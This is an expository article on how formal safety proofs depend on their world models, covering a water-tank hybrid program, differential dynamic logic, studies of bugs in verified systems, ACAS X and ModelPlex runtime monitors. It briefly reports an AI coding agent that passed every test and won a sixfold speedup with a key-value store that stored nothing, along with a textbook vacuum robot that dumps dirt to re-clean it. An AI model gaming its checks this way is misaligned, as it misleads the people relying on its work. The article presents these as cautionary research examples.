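# What formal safety guarantees survive when the world model behind them is wrong

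## What a safety proof says, and the ways its model can be wrong

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, so engineers have applied proof to processor circuits, operating-system kernels, railway control and airborne collision avoidance. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verification tool reports whether the property holds and, if it does not, normally gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

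Those inputs do not include the machine itself or the place where it will run. If the road is more slippery than the model assumes, or a valve sticks, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the system may do harm. The same is true of AI software agents, and nobody has described their surroundings (other people's computers, markets, human beings) with much precision. Whether a guarantee survives a wrong model depends on how the proof uses the model, so it helps to follow one small proof from beginning to end.

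### A water tank

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives the example of a water tank with an inlet pipe and an outlet pipe. A digital controller measures the water level x from time to time and adjusts the flow, and the level must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The tank and controller form a hybrid system, meaning one that combines discrete software decisions with continuous physical change. The controller acts at separate moments, and the water rises or falls smoothly in between.

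Mitsch and Platzer write such a system in a notation called hybrid programs. The controller comes first. With one valve on each pipe, it could look like this:

    (vin := 1 ∪ vin := 0); (vout := 1 ∪ vout := 0)

The sign := gives a variable a value (here 1 for open and 0 for closed), ∪ runs either its left or its right side without settling which, and the semicolon runs one step after another. But only the combined effect of the valves on the water matters, so Mitsch and Platzer replace them with a single number f, the net flow in litres per second:

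    f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)

The starred assignment sets f to any real number. The question mark is a test, which discards the run unless the condition after it holds. Together they describe a controller that picks a flow between one litre per second out and one litre per second in, with the method of choosing deliberately left unspecified.

The program then models the physics with the differential equation x′ = f, which makes the level x change at the rate f (with the level also measured in litres). The attached condition x ≥ 0 keeps the level from going negative. A differential equation in a hybrid program can run for any length of time, so the model also needs a clock t, which starts at 0 after each decision and may not pass ε, the longest time between the controller's decisions. A star around the whole program repeats it any number of times.

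One flaw remains, since this controller may pour water into a full tank. The cure is to limit the inflow so that the tank cannot fill up before the controller's next turn. The room left is m − x and the longest wait is ε, which gives the finished model:

    control:      f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
    water:        t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}
    whole model:  (control; water)∗

With 99 litres in a 100-litre tank and an ε of one second, the controller may let in at most one litre per second.

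The logic for proving things about such programs is differential dynamic logic, or dL. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds it on ordinary logic and arithmetic plus two operators, known as modalities. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α. The formula ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one. Safety is a matter for the box, and the goal of a safety proof has the shape

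    φ → [α*]ψ

where α is one pass through the loop and α* the whole loop, φ describes the permitted starting states, and ψ is the specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe. For the tank, φ requires a level between 0 and m and a positive ε, and ψ is 0 ≤ x ≤ m. "After every run" may sound too weak, as if the tank could overflow halfway through and recover. It cannot, because the differential equation may stop at any moment, and so every moment is the end of some run.

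There are infinitely many runs, so the proof cannot check each one. It uses an invariant instead, which is a condition J that holds at the start (φ → J), that one pass through the loop preserves (J → [α]J), and that implies the specification (J → ψ). If all three formulas hold, J is true after one pass, therefore after two, and so on.

For the tank, the specification serves as the invariant, and only the middle formula is nontrivial to prove. Suppose the level x lies between 0 and m. The controller picks a flow f no larger than (m − x)/ε, and after t seconds, with t at most ε, the level is x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen. If f is positive, f·t is at most m − x, so the level is at most m. The lower bound follows from the condition x ≥ 0 in the model.

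Most invariants are harder to find. Platzer's simplest example is a ball dropped from height H, with the specification that it never rises above H. This is not an invariant, because a ball at height H that is still moving upwards satisfies it now and breaks it a moment later. The invariant must also include the velocity v and the gravitational constant g. It combines conservation of energy, 2gx = 2gH − v², with the condition x ≥ 0, where x is the ball's height.

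### What the proof takes for granted

The box in [α*]ψ ranges only over the model's runs. Every condition in the program that discards runs therefore makes the proof easier, whether or not the condition holds for real tanks. A modeller could even write the test ?false, which discards every run, and then prove any property.

In the tank model, the condition x ≥ 0 is harmless, since real tanks never hold a negative amount of water. The condition t ≤ ε, however, can fail in practice. Suppose the tank holds 99 of its 100 litres and the controller sets the inflow to one litre per second, but the processor hangs and the controller next runs after two seconds instead of one. The tank would then have to hold 101 litres. This does not contradict the proof, because the model contains no run in which the controller is late. The guarantee assumes that the controller is on time, and it no longer applies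 when that or any other premise is false.

Mitsch and Platzer state exactly when safety carries over to the real system, which they call γ. Writing ρ for the pairs of states (before and after) that a system can connect, the condition is

    ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*)

In words, the real system does only what the model allows, but it need not do everything the model allows. A controller that never uses more than half the permitted inflow fits the model, and so does one that runs more often than once every ε seconds.

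The same principle holds between two programs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses an extension of dL in which α ≤ β means that β can reach every state that α can reach. One of its axioms is α ≤ β → ([β]P → [α]P), which means that whatever holds after all runs of the more permissive program also holds after all runs of the stricter one. An engineer who refines a design can therefore prove α ≤ β and keep the old safety result. The engineer can't prove the same relation between the last program and the physical tank, because that would require the tank itself as a formula, which nobody has.

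A safety proof applies to a model, and other evidence has to show that the model matches the real system. Platzer gives the example of renaming a file that contains a model of a bouncing ball to car.kyx. The proof still succeeds, but no car becomes safer. Mitsch and Platzer propose using monitors to check the match while the system runs.

In the late 1980s the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no mathematical proof can guarantee what a program does once a physical machine executes it. Paulson (2025), a verification researcher, replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that this argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He grants that all models simplify, but points out that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has had dramatic effects. Paulson seems right, because a conditional guarantee is worth having whenever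 there is separate evidence for the condition, as there is for much of physics and engineering. The guarantee is worth much less where that evidence is weak, and how weak it is depends on what kind of mistake the model might contain.

### The ways a model can be wrong

The mildest kind of error is a wrong parameter, where the equations have the right form but a number in them is off. One example is a value of ε that is too small for the real processor. Another is the damping coefficient c in Platzer's model of a bouncing ball. He sets it to 1 to keep the notation short, so the modeled ball loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so a check of real bounces against the model would fail.

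A model's dynamics are wrong when its equations have the wrong form. The equation x′ = f, for example, ignores disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow. If the controller uses its whole allowance and the real inflow is two per cent above the setting, the tank can end up slightly too full.

A missing variable, such as rain falling into an open tank, is worse because the model cannot represent the relevant fact at all. A famous example dates from 1960, when the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack (Ladkin 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985) asks whether a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented this. The proof would not have helped if the people who modelled the sky had left out the moon. Seshia and colleagues expect the problem to be common for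 AI. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone model what each of them can do.

Sensors and actuators can also fail. The proof treats x as the actual level, but the controller only has a reading of it. If the float sticks at 50 litres, the controller will keep the inflow open while the tank overflows. A jammed valve can also cause an overflow, because the actual flow then differs from the safe flow the controller chose.

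The description of the agent may also be wrong. In the tank model, the agent is the controller, and the model describes it only by a single test on f. That leaves very little to get wrong, because the proof covers any controller that respects the limit, however it works inside. It does not cover a controller that breaks the limit. Traditional verification could largely take the agent's description for granted because, as Seshia and colleagues point out, the system was a program or a circuit that engineers knew exactly. A trained neural network is much harder to describe, and if it keeps learning, a correct description may become wrong within months.

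A wrong specification is a different kind of failure, because it can occur even when the model is perfect and every premise is true. The proof then holds but guarantees the wrong property. The tank's specification permits a level of 0, so a controller that drains the town's whole water supply is provably safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor so that it can clean up the same dirt again. They also note that the two kinds of failure can combine, when satisfying the specification does harm only because a premise is false. The tank's controller could keep the level below m by opening the drain, which is harmless unless somebody has connected the drain to a cellar.

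This distinction now matters in practice because of AI coding agents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps values under names and returns them on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test, but its program stored nothing. The benchmark used predictable values, and the program computed them each time. The paper identifies two faults. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the values it receives (a "requirement gap"), and the test environment contained only predictable values, whereas real values are arbitrary (a "model gap"). Fixing either gap would not have fixed the other. A machine-checked proof closes neither, but it does rule out a third problem, in which a program passes its tests while violating its written requirements in the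 modelled environment.

### Inaccurate and unsound models

A safety proof can apply to the real system even if its model is inaccurate, meaning that the model differs from the system in some respect. The condition ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*) requires only that the model allow everything the real system can do. If the system can do something the model rules out, the model is unsound for the purposes of the proof. A model that allows more behaviour than the real system shows is an over-approximation, and it can be very inaccurate and still support the proof.

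The finished tank model is inaccurate in this way. Its last revision dropped the upper limit of one litre per second on the inflow. With an empty 100-litre tank and an ε of one second, the model allows an inflow of 100 litres per second, which the pipe could never deliver. The proof covers that inflow as well as everything the pipe can do. We can repair the ball model the same way. If we replace c = 1 with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 and weaken the invariant from an equation to 2gx ≤ 2gH − v², the proof covers every ball that loses speed at a bounce, and no one has to measure how much.

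Over-approximation can even make up for a missing variable, provided someone suspects that something is missing. If unknown sources can add as much as D litres per second to the tank, the equation becomes x′ = f + d, with d anywhere between 0 and D. The controller's limit drops to (m − x)/ε − D, and the proof works much as before, even if the model doesn't include the weather.

However, the drain removes at most one litre per second. If D is larger than that, the controller has no permitted flow when the tank is full. The test then discards every continuation, and [α*]ψ remains true because no run is left to violate it, even though rain would keep falling into the real tank. Ruling this out requires proving a formula with the diamond modality to show that the controller has at least one permitted action in every state the invariant allows.

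An over-approximate model can be good evidence that something never happens, but it doesn't support claims about what the system can achieve. In the model above, an empty tank can fill within a second, while the real pipe needs a hundred seconds to fill it.

The most developed recent treatment is by Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call a model reachset-conformant if, for all permitted starting states and inputs, the outputs it can produce at each time step include every output the real system can produce at that step. To build one, they add an uncertainty set to an ordinary model and make the set just large enough for the predictions to enclose all measured runs. On a test bench for car brakes, a single model of this kind covered all operating conditions and hardware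 variants. In a separate demonstration on the same bench, they built an over-approximate model of a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. The weak point is that the definition covers all permitted inputs but measurements exist for only finitely many, so the guarantee of containment is statistical rather than certain.

A permissive model also has a drawback, because its wider predictions are more likely to overlap with the unsafe region, and any overlap blocks the proof even if the real system is safe. A tank model that allowed any inflow at any time would be sound but would prove nothing about overflow. Seshia and colleagues think this problem is likely for a car in city traffic, where an over-approximate model would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless. Physics keeps the range of possible behaviour narrow for a brake or a tank, but it is much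 less clear whether anything does the same for the surroundings of a general-purpose AI agent.

### The question in AI safety

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2015, states the problem clearly for AI safety. It points out that engineers define the correctness of traditional software relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas AI systems, and robots above all, operate in environments "at best partially known by the system designer". The survey gives a verification theorem the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", which is the tank's formula with the premises about the world moved to the front.

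The survey doesn't solve this problem, but it mentions a way around it, which is to prove only that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. It also calls for a general theory connecting formal specifications with physical states of affairs, though it notes that good engineering standards might work better than formal proof for large AI systems.

Nine years later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI safety around proofs of this conditional kind. The scheme has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an inspectable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not. Researchers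 disagree sharply about whether anyone could build such a world model for an open environment. The proposal requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate, but it does not require the model to be exact.

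## How formally verified systems have failed in practice

Researchers have tested several formally verified systems thoroughly and found very few faults in the parts the proofs covered. Most faults were in what the proofs assumed to be correct: the model of the surroundings, the code that connects a verified program to its computer, or the specification. Tests and code reviews, not accidents, revealed nearly all of them.

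### Proofs that are true and empty

A small change to the water tank is enough to make its safety proof worthless. The model already rules out negative levels with the condition x ≥ 0. Suppose a modeller reasons that a tank can't hold more than its capacity either, and adds x ≤ m:

    {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ 0 ≤ x ≤ m}

No run of this model contains an overflow, so the proof now succeeds for every controller, even one that never closes the inlet. Checking that the model has at least one run would not expose the mistake, because the model has many runs that end before the tank is full.

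Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, analyse two less obvious versions of this mistake in dL. Their example is a car that must stop before an obstacle. In each pass through the loop, the model places the obstacle, the ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either accepts the request or brakes. The car then moves for at most ε seconds. With x for the car's position, v for its speed and o for the obstacle's position, the first three steps are:

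    obstacle:    o := ∗; ?(o − x ≥ v²/2b)
    driving:     a := ∗; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)
    controller:  brake if o − x < v·ε + A·ε²/2

A is the greatest acceleration, b is the braking the car can count on, and v²/2b is the distance it needs to stop. The controller is faulty because it makes sure only that the car can't reach the obstacle before the next decision, and ignores the room the car will then need for braking. The test in the first line looks reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the car.

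KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, nevertheless proves that the car never passes the obstacle, using the invariant x ≤ o. Suppose the car is stationary one metre from the obstacle, with ε = 1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². The driving software requests 1.8 m/s². Even a full second at maximum acceleration would carry the car only one metre, so the controller accepts. A second later the car has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s, so it needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 left. A real car would hit the obstacle. In the model, the next pass begins by placing the obstacle again, and the test discards every run in which it is less than 0.54 metres from the car. This leaves only runs in which the obstacle has jumped forward to at least 1.44 metres from where the car started.

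Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller, because its safety depends on the environment getting out of the way. Their remedy is a second formula to prove alongside the safety theorem. The modeller first writes down a relation R, which lists the moves the environment must always be free to make. For the car, R says that the obstacle may stay where it is or move further off. The extra formula, with J for the invariant, is

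    J ∧ R(o, o⁺) → ⟨obstacle⟩(o = o⁺)

Whenever the invariant holds, the model must still allow the obstacle to be at any next position o⁺ that R permits. The invariant x ≤ o fails this condition because it holds at 0.9 metres, where the model no longer lets the obstacle stay put. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(o − x), meets the condition. It means that the car can still stop in time. The faulty controller does not preserve this invariant, so the proof correctly fails.

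In the second error, the assumptions are so strong that they guarantee safety without the controller. Suppose the designers also require the driving software never to request an acceleration that would take the car further than its current braking distance before the next decision. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car is safe in the model whatever the safety controller does, and the same faulty controller passes again. To rule out this error, Selvaraj and colleagues delete the controller from the model and check that at least one run starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and ends in a state that breaks it. If there is no such run, the proof has not tested the controller.

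They then repair the controller by adding (v + A·ε)²/2b to the distance it requires, which is the room the car needs to stop after a full period of acceleration. In the example above, the repaired controller would require about 1.67 metres and keep the car where it is, because only one metre is available. This version passes both checks and the safety proof, as does an older model of the European Train Control System, which Platzer and Quesel had verified in 2009.

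A machine can check both conditions, which is an improvement on asking a colleague to read the model. But the modeller supplies R, so the check offers no protection against a move that nobody thought to list. The problem also arises outside dL, for example in reactive synthesis, where software automatically constructs a controller from a requirement of the form "if the environment does A, the system achieves G". The controller can meet this requirement by forcing the environment into a position where A is impossible. A check during operation might not save the car either. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that by the time such a check detected that the obstacle had not moved, it would be too late to brake.

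### Faults at the edge of the proof

Software offers better statistics, because testers can run a verified program millions of times. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and the protocols that keep them consistent are hard to program. The team read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that disturbed the network and file system in ways a real operating system permits, such as duplicating packets or interrupting a write to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

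The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the thin layer of code and libraries through which the verified program uses the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from mistaken assumptions about how computers behave. Verdi's server code relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar's servers applied duplicated packets twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old data snapshot before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to keep a service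 running when machines fail.

One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify because it occurred in a function generated from verified code. The function, part of Verdi, lists the log entries another server has missed. When that server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof covered the list the function computes but not the memory it uses. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime rather than the verified code. That is fair, but the distinction might not matter to an operator whose servers had all gone down.

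The bugs in the verification tools were more alarming. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output after the summary, so it missed the message that the prover had crashed. It then reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The IronFleet package also shipped with mismatched libraries that made the prover crash, so the two faults occurred together.

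One of the two specification bugs resembles the "requirement gap" that Krentsel and colleagues describe. IronFleet's specification did not require each client request to take effect exactly once. The program did ensure this, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness for replicated servers did not require exactly-once execution. The other bug was a small example of an empty proof. An assertion in one of Chapar's example clients repeated the condition of the if-statement around it, so it could never fail.

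Fonseca and colleagues suggest that they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems because verification adds redundancy. A verified component fails only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single mistake can cause a bug in the shim layer. Two observations support this. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs. And when the team sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The team warns against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users to report problems.

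The evidence from compilers is stronger, because the same test can be run on verified and unverified compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

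One of the eleven was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which processes the source program before the verified stages. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that the real processor doesn't have. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

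Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, which optimises the program, but they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. This is good evidence because Csmith's designers aimed it at the middle of the compiler, though it didn't test some of the language, including floating-point numbers, strings and recursion. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

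Neither study measures how often verified systems fail in everyday use, and four programs are a small sample. The studies support the narrower conclusion that verification removed the faults within its scope, and that the remaining faults were in its premises, including the premise that the verification tool works. This fits the experience of safety engineers. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count stating what a system assumes about its environment among the most difficult and error-prone parts of engineering it. For the software, at least, the premises were short enough to test. The connecting code and specifications were a few hundred lines long, and Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

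### Aircraft collision avoidance

A physical system depends more heavily on its model because nobody can test every pilot and every aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend, or keep the vertical speed within a limit. It bases this advice on a huge table of scores that its designers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

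The table is too large to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a region of positions and speeds for each piece of advice. Following the advice from within its region prevents a near collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved these regions correct in dL and compared them with the table.

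The model assumes that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the system strengthens earlier advice, the pilot responds within three seconds and with at least a third of gravity. The pilot may respond sooner or harder than this, so the model covers everything an obedient pilot might do. It restricts the other aircraft, the intruder, much more, assuming that it flies in a straight line at constant speed and never turns, climbs more steeply or levels off.

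A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, reports checking all 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The first test was whether the advice would be safe if the pilot followed it forever, and it covered the 196 billion situations in which no earlier advice was in force. In about 15 billion of these, or roughly 8 per cent, the table's advice failed although some other advice would have passed. In a further 10 to 13 billion, no available advice passed.

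Most of these failures are less serious than they sound, because ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. When a second test allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Not all of the remaining counterexamples are dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

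Some of the advice was plainly bad, however. In one counterexample to the first test, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder 600 feet higher, which is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot acts, the climbing aircraft will pass more than 500 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. But the table's advice to the pilot is not to climb. A pilot who levels off at once will be about 30 feet from the intruder's altitude when they pass, unless the system changes its advice in time. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were correcting it.

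The results help find faults, but they fall well short of proving that ACAS X is safe. The comparison assumes perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are. It also covers only the points stored in the table, while in flight the system interpolates between them, so Jeannin and colleagues describe it as a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

The intruder that never manoeuvres seems to me a weaker premise than either of these.

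*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticises earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for restricting the intruder's manoeuvres so severely that their guarantees have limited value in real encounters. The 2015 paper acknowledges that its model does not handle an intruder with its own collision avoidance system. Its proof therefore does not cover encounters in which two airliners both react, which would be normal once ACAS X is installed on all large aircraft, as planned.

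The assumption that pilots follow the system's advisories can also fail. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The ACAS X model doesn't include an air traffic controller, so it doesn't cover cases where a pilot follows the controller instead of the system.

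## Checking at runtime that the world follows the verified model

Many premises of a safety proof can't be proved in advance but can be checked while the system runs. For example, a computer in the cockpit can observe whether a pilot reacts within five seconds. A clock can show whether the water tank's controller ran on time, and a gauge can show whether the level rose as the model predicts. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer first presented in 2014, turns a verified model into short arithmetic checks, called monitors, that run alongside the controller. While the monitors pass, the safety proof applies to what the real system has done so far.

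A computer can check the real system against the model one step at a time, by recording the state at two successive moments and testing whether the model could have moved from the first to the second. No number of these checks can prove that the model allows everything the real system will ever do, ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*).

### Why a safety alarm comes too late

Monitoring the specification itself detects a violation too late to prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer point out that if an alarm sounds when the tank's level leaves the range from 0 to m, the tank has already overflowed.

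Monitoring the invariant J can give an earlier alarm than monitoring the specification, because J is often stricter, but the alarm can still come too late. For example, the car that must stop before an obstacle has the invariant v² ≤ 2b(o − x), which fails before the car hits anything, but only when the car can no longer stop in time. The proof shows that the controller preserves J if J already holds (J → [α]J), so it guarantees nothing once J is false. For the tank, an invariant alarm gives no warning before the violation, because J and the specification are the same formula.

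An invariant alarm also doesn't use all the available evidence. Suppose the tank is half full and the level keeps rising although the inlet is shut. J is still true, but the model no longer describes this tank, so the proof gives no assurance about the next minute. An alarm at this point would leave plenty of time to act.

In *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer considers how a computer could check each part of the safety formula φ → [(control; physics)*]ψ. The starting conditions φ need checking only once, and the system should stay off if they don't hold. Monitoring the specification ψ would detect a violation only after it had happened. A controller monitor checks each of the controller's decisions and can replace a bad one before it takes effect. Physics has no source code to check, so a model monitor compares observed changes with the model. A mismatch can trigger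 only the best available fallback, an action prepared in advance.

### From a question about runs to arithmetic

The model monitor has to answer whether the verified model could have produced the last observed change. To put this into dL, write x, f and t for the tank's level, flow and clock at the earlier moment, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the values recorded at the later one. Mitsch and Platzer abbreviate the statement that the variables have reached their recorded later values as Υ⁺:

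    Υ⁺:  x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺

The monitor is then the formula

    ⟨α*⟩Υ⁺

which means that the model has at least one run from the earlier values to the later ones. They prove that this formula is true of two states exactly when the pair belongs to ρ(α*). The monitor uses the diamond instead of the safety proof's box, because a single run is enough to explain an observation.

The formula ⟨α*⟩Υ⁺ is in principle a perfect monitor, but to evaluate it directly, a computer would have to search through all possible numbers of passes, real-valued flows and durations, and solve a differential equation, before the controller's next turn. ModelPlex does this work in advance, using a theorem prover to replace the formula, step by step, with a simpler one that implies it. The simpler formula may raise false alarms by rejecting some changes that the model allows, but it never accepts a change the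 model rules out.

The loop goes first. One pass is a special case of any number of passes, so ⟨α⟩Υ⁺ → ⟨α*⟩Υ⁺, and it is enough to check a single pass each time the controller runs:

    ⟨f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}⟩Υ⁺

Next come the controller's choices. For the diamond, the starred assignment to f means that some value of f works, and the test becomes a condition on that value:

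    ∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  ⟨t := 0; water⟩Υ⁺ )

Here "water" is short for the differential equation. If the controller chose between two programs with ∪, the result would be two formulas joined by "or".

The differential equation has a simple solution. After T seconds the clock shows T and the level is x + f·T. A run exists if some duration T leads to the recorded values without breaking the attached conditions on the way:

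    ∃f ∃T ≥ 0 ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
                ∧ ∀s from 0 to T (x + f·s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε)
                ∧ x⁺ = x + f·T ∧ f⁺ = f ∧ t⁺ = T )

The last line identifies both unknowns, since f must be f⁺ and T must be t⁺. That leaves the condition on every intermediate moment s. The modelled level moves in a straight line, so if it is not negative at either end, it is not negative in between. The prover reaches the same conclusion by quantifier elimination, an algorithm that turns a statement about all or some real numbers into an equivalent one without "all" or "some". What remains is the tank's model monitor:

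    −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε           the model allows this flow
    ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺               the level changed as the flow predicts
    ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0        the level was never below empty
    ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε                   the controller was on time

The derivation is a proof attempt that cannot succeed, because ⟨α*⟩Υ⁺ would have to hold for all values and the tank can't get from every state to every other. The prover discards whatever it can prove, leaving the conditions that depend on what actually happens. Platzer describes the result as a proof done mostly ahead of time, with a few gaps that measurements fill while the system runs.

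An engineer could write the tank's monitor by hand, but could easily make a mistake. For example, they might turn the model's assignment t := 0 into the condition t⁺ = 0, which would reject every interval longer than an instant. In Platzer's example of a ball, a less obvious mistake is to check only energy conservation, 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², while the ball is in the air. That equation also holds if a falling ball suddenly moves upwards at the same height and speed. The monitor also needs the condition v⁺ ≤ v, because gravity can only reduce the upward velocity.

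### The tank's monitor with numbers

For example, a tank's maximum m might be a mark at 10 litres, slightly below the rim. If the level is 9.5 litres and ε is one second, the model allows an inflow of at most (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.6, the controller monitor rejects this before the valve moves, and a fallback such as opening the drain takes over.

Suppose the controller requests 0.5, which passes, and runs again after exactly one second. The model predicts a level of 9.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.0 litres. There are three cases to consider:

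| Reading after one second | Model monitor | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 litres | passes | the level is at the mark |
| 9.9 litres | fails | the tank is safe |
| 10.1 litres | fails | the level has already passed the mark |

The monitor raises an alarm at 9.9 litres even though that level is safe. A small leak or a slightly weak pump would cause this, because the equation x′ = f allows only one level after one second and the monitor checks for exactly that level. The monitor also raises an alarm when the controller tries to drain an empty tank. The controller may choose a flow of −1 when x is 0, but the model then predicts a negative level, which its own conditions rule out, while a real tank stays empty. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that monitors for exact models are likely to trigger the fallback "rather often", and they recommend building the expected errors of sensors, clocks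 and valves into the verified model.

The alarm at 10.1 litres is correct but late. A more permissive model would not fix this, because the model monitor checks only changes that have already happened. Earlier warning requires a prediction monitor, which checks whether the chosen action would stay safe even if the world deviated from the model by a stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer ran both monitors in a simulation of a tank with a two-second control interval. At four seconds, the controller requested an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor detected the request immediately, and the fallback drained some water. From 12 to 14 seconds, the simulation added a disturbance of 0.05 to a flow that the model allowed. The controller monitor did not react because nothing was wrong with the decision, but the model monitor detected the mismatch at 14 seconds. The fallback then kept the tank safe, though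 only because the disturbance was small.

The simulation shows why both checks are useful. The model monitor includes the flow limit, so it would also have caught the unsafe request, but one control interval later, after the water had begun to flow.

### What a pass proves

The correctness theorem for model monitors is about a sequence of observed states ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, …. The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true of the state, or pair of states, on its left.

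    If   φ → [α*]ψ has a proof,
         ν₀ ⊨ φ,
         and (νᵢ, νᵢ₊₁) ⊨ ⟨α*⟩Υ⁺ for every i < n,
    then νₙ ⊨ ψ.

In words, if the system started in a permitted state and every change since then has passed the monitor, the present state is safe. A change passes only if the model could have made it. Because α* may repeat any number of times, these changes form a single run of the model from ν₀ to νₙ, and the original safety proof covers all such runs. The same argument shows that the invariant J holds at νₙ, which the controller needs for its next decision.

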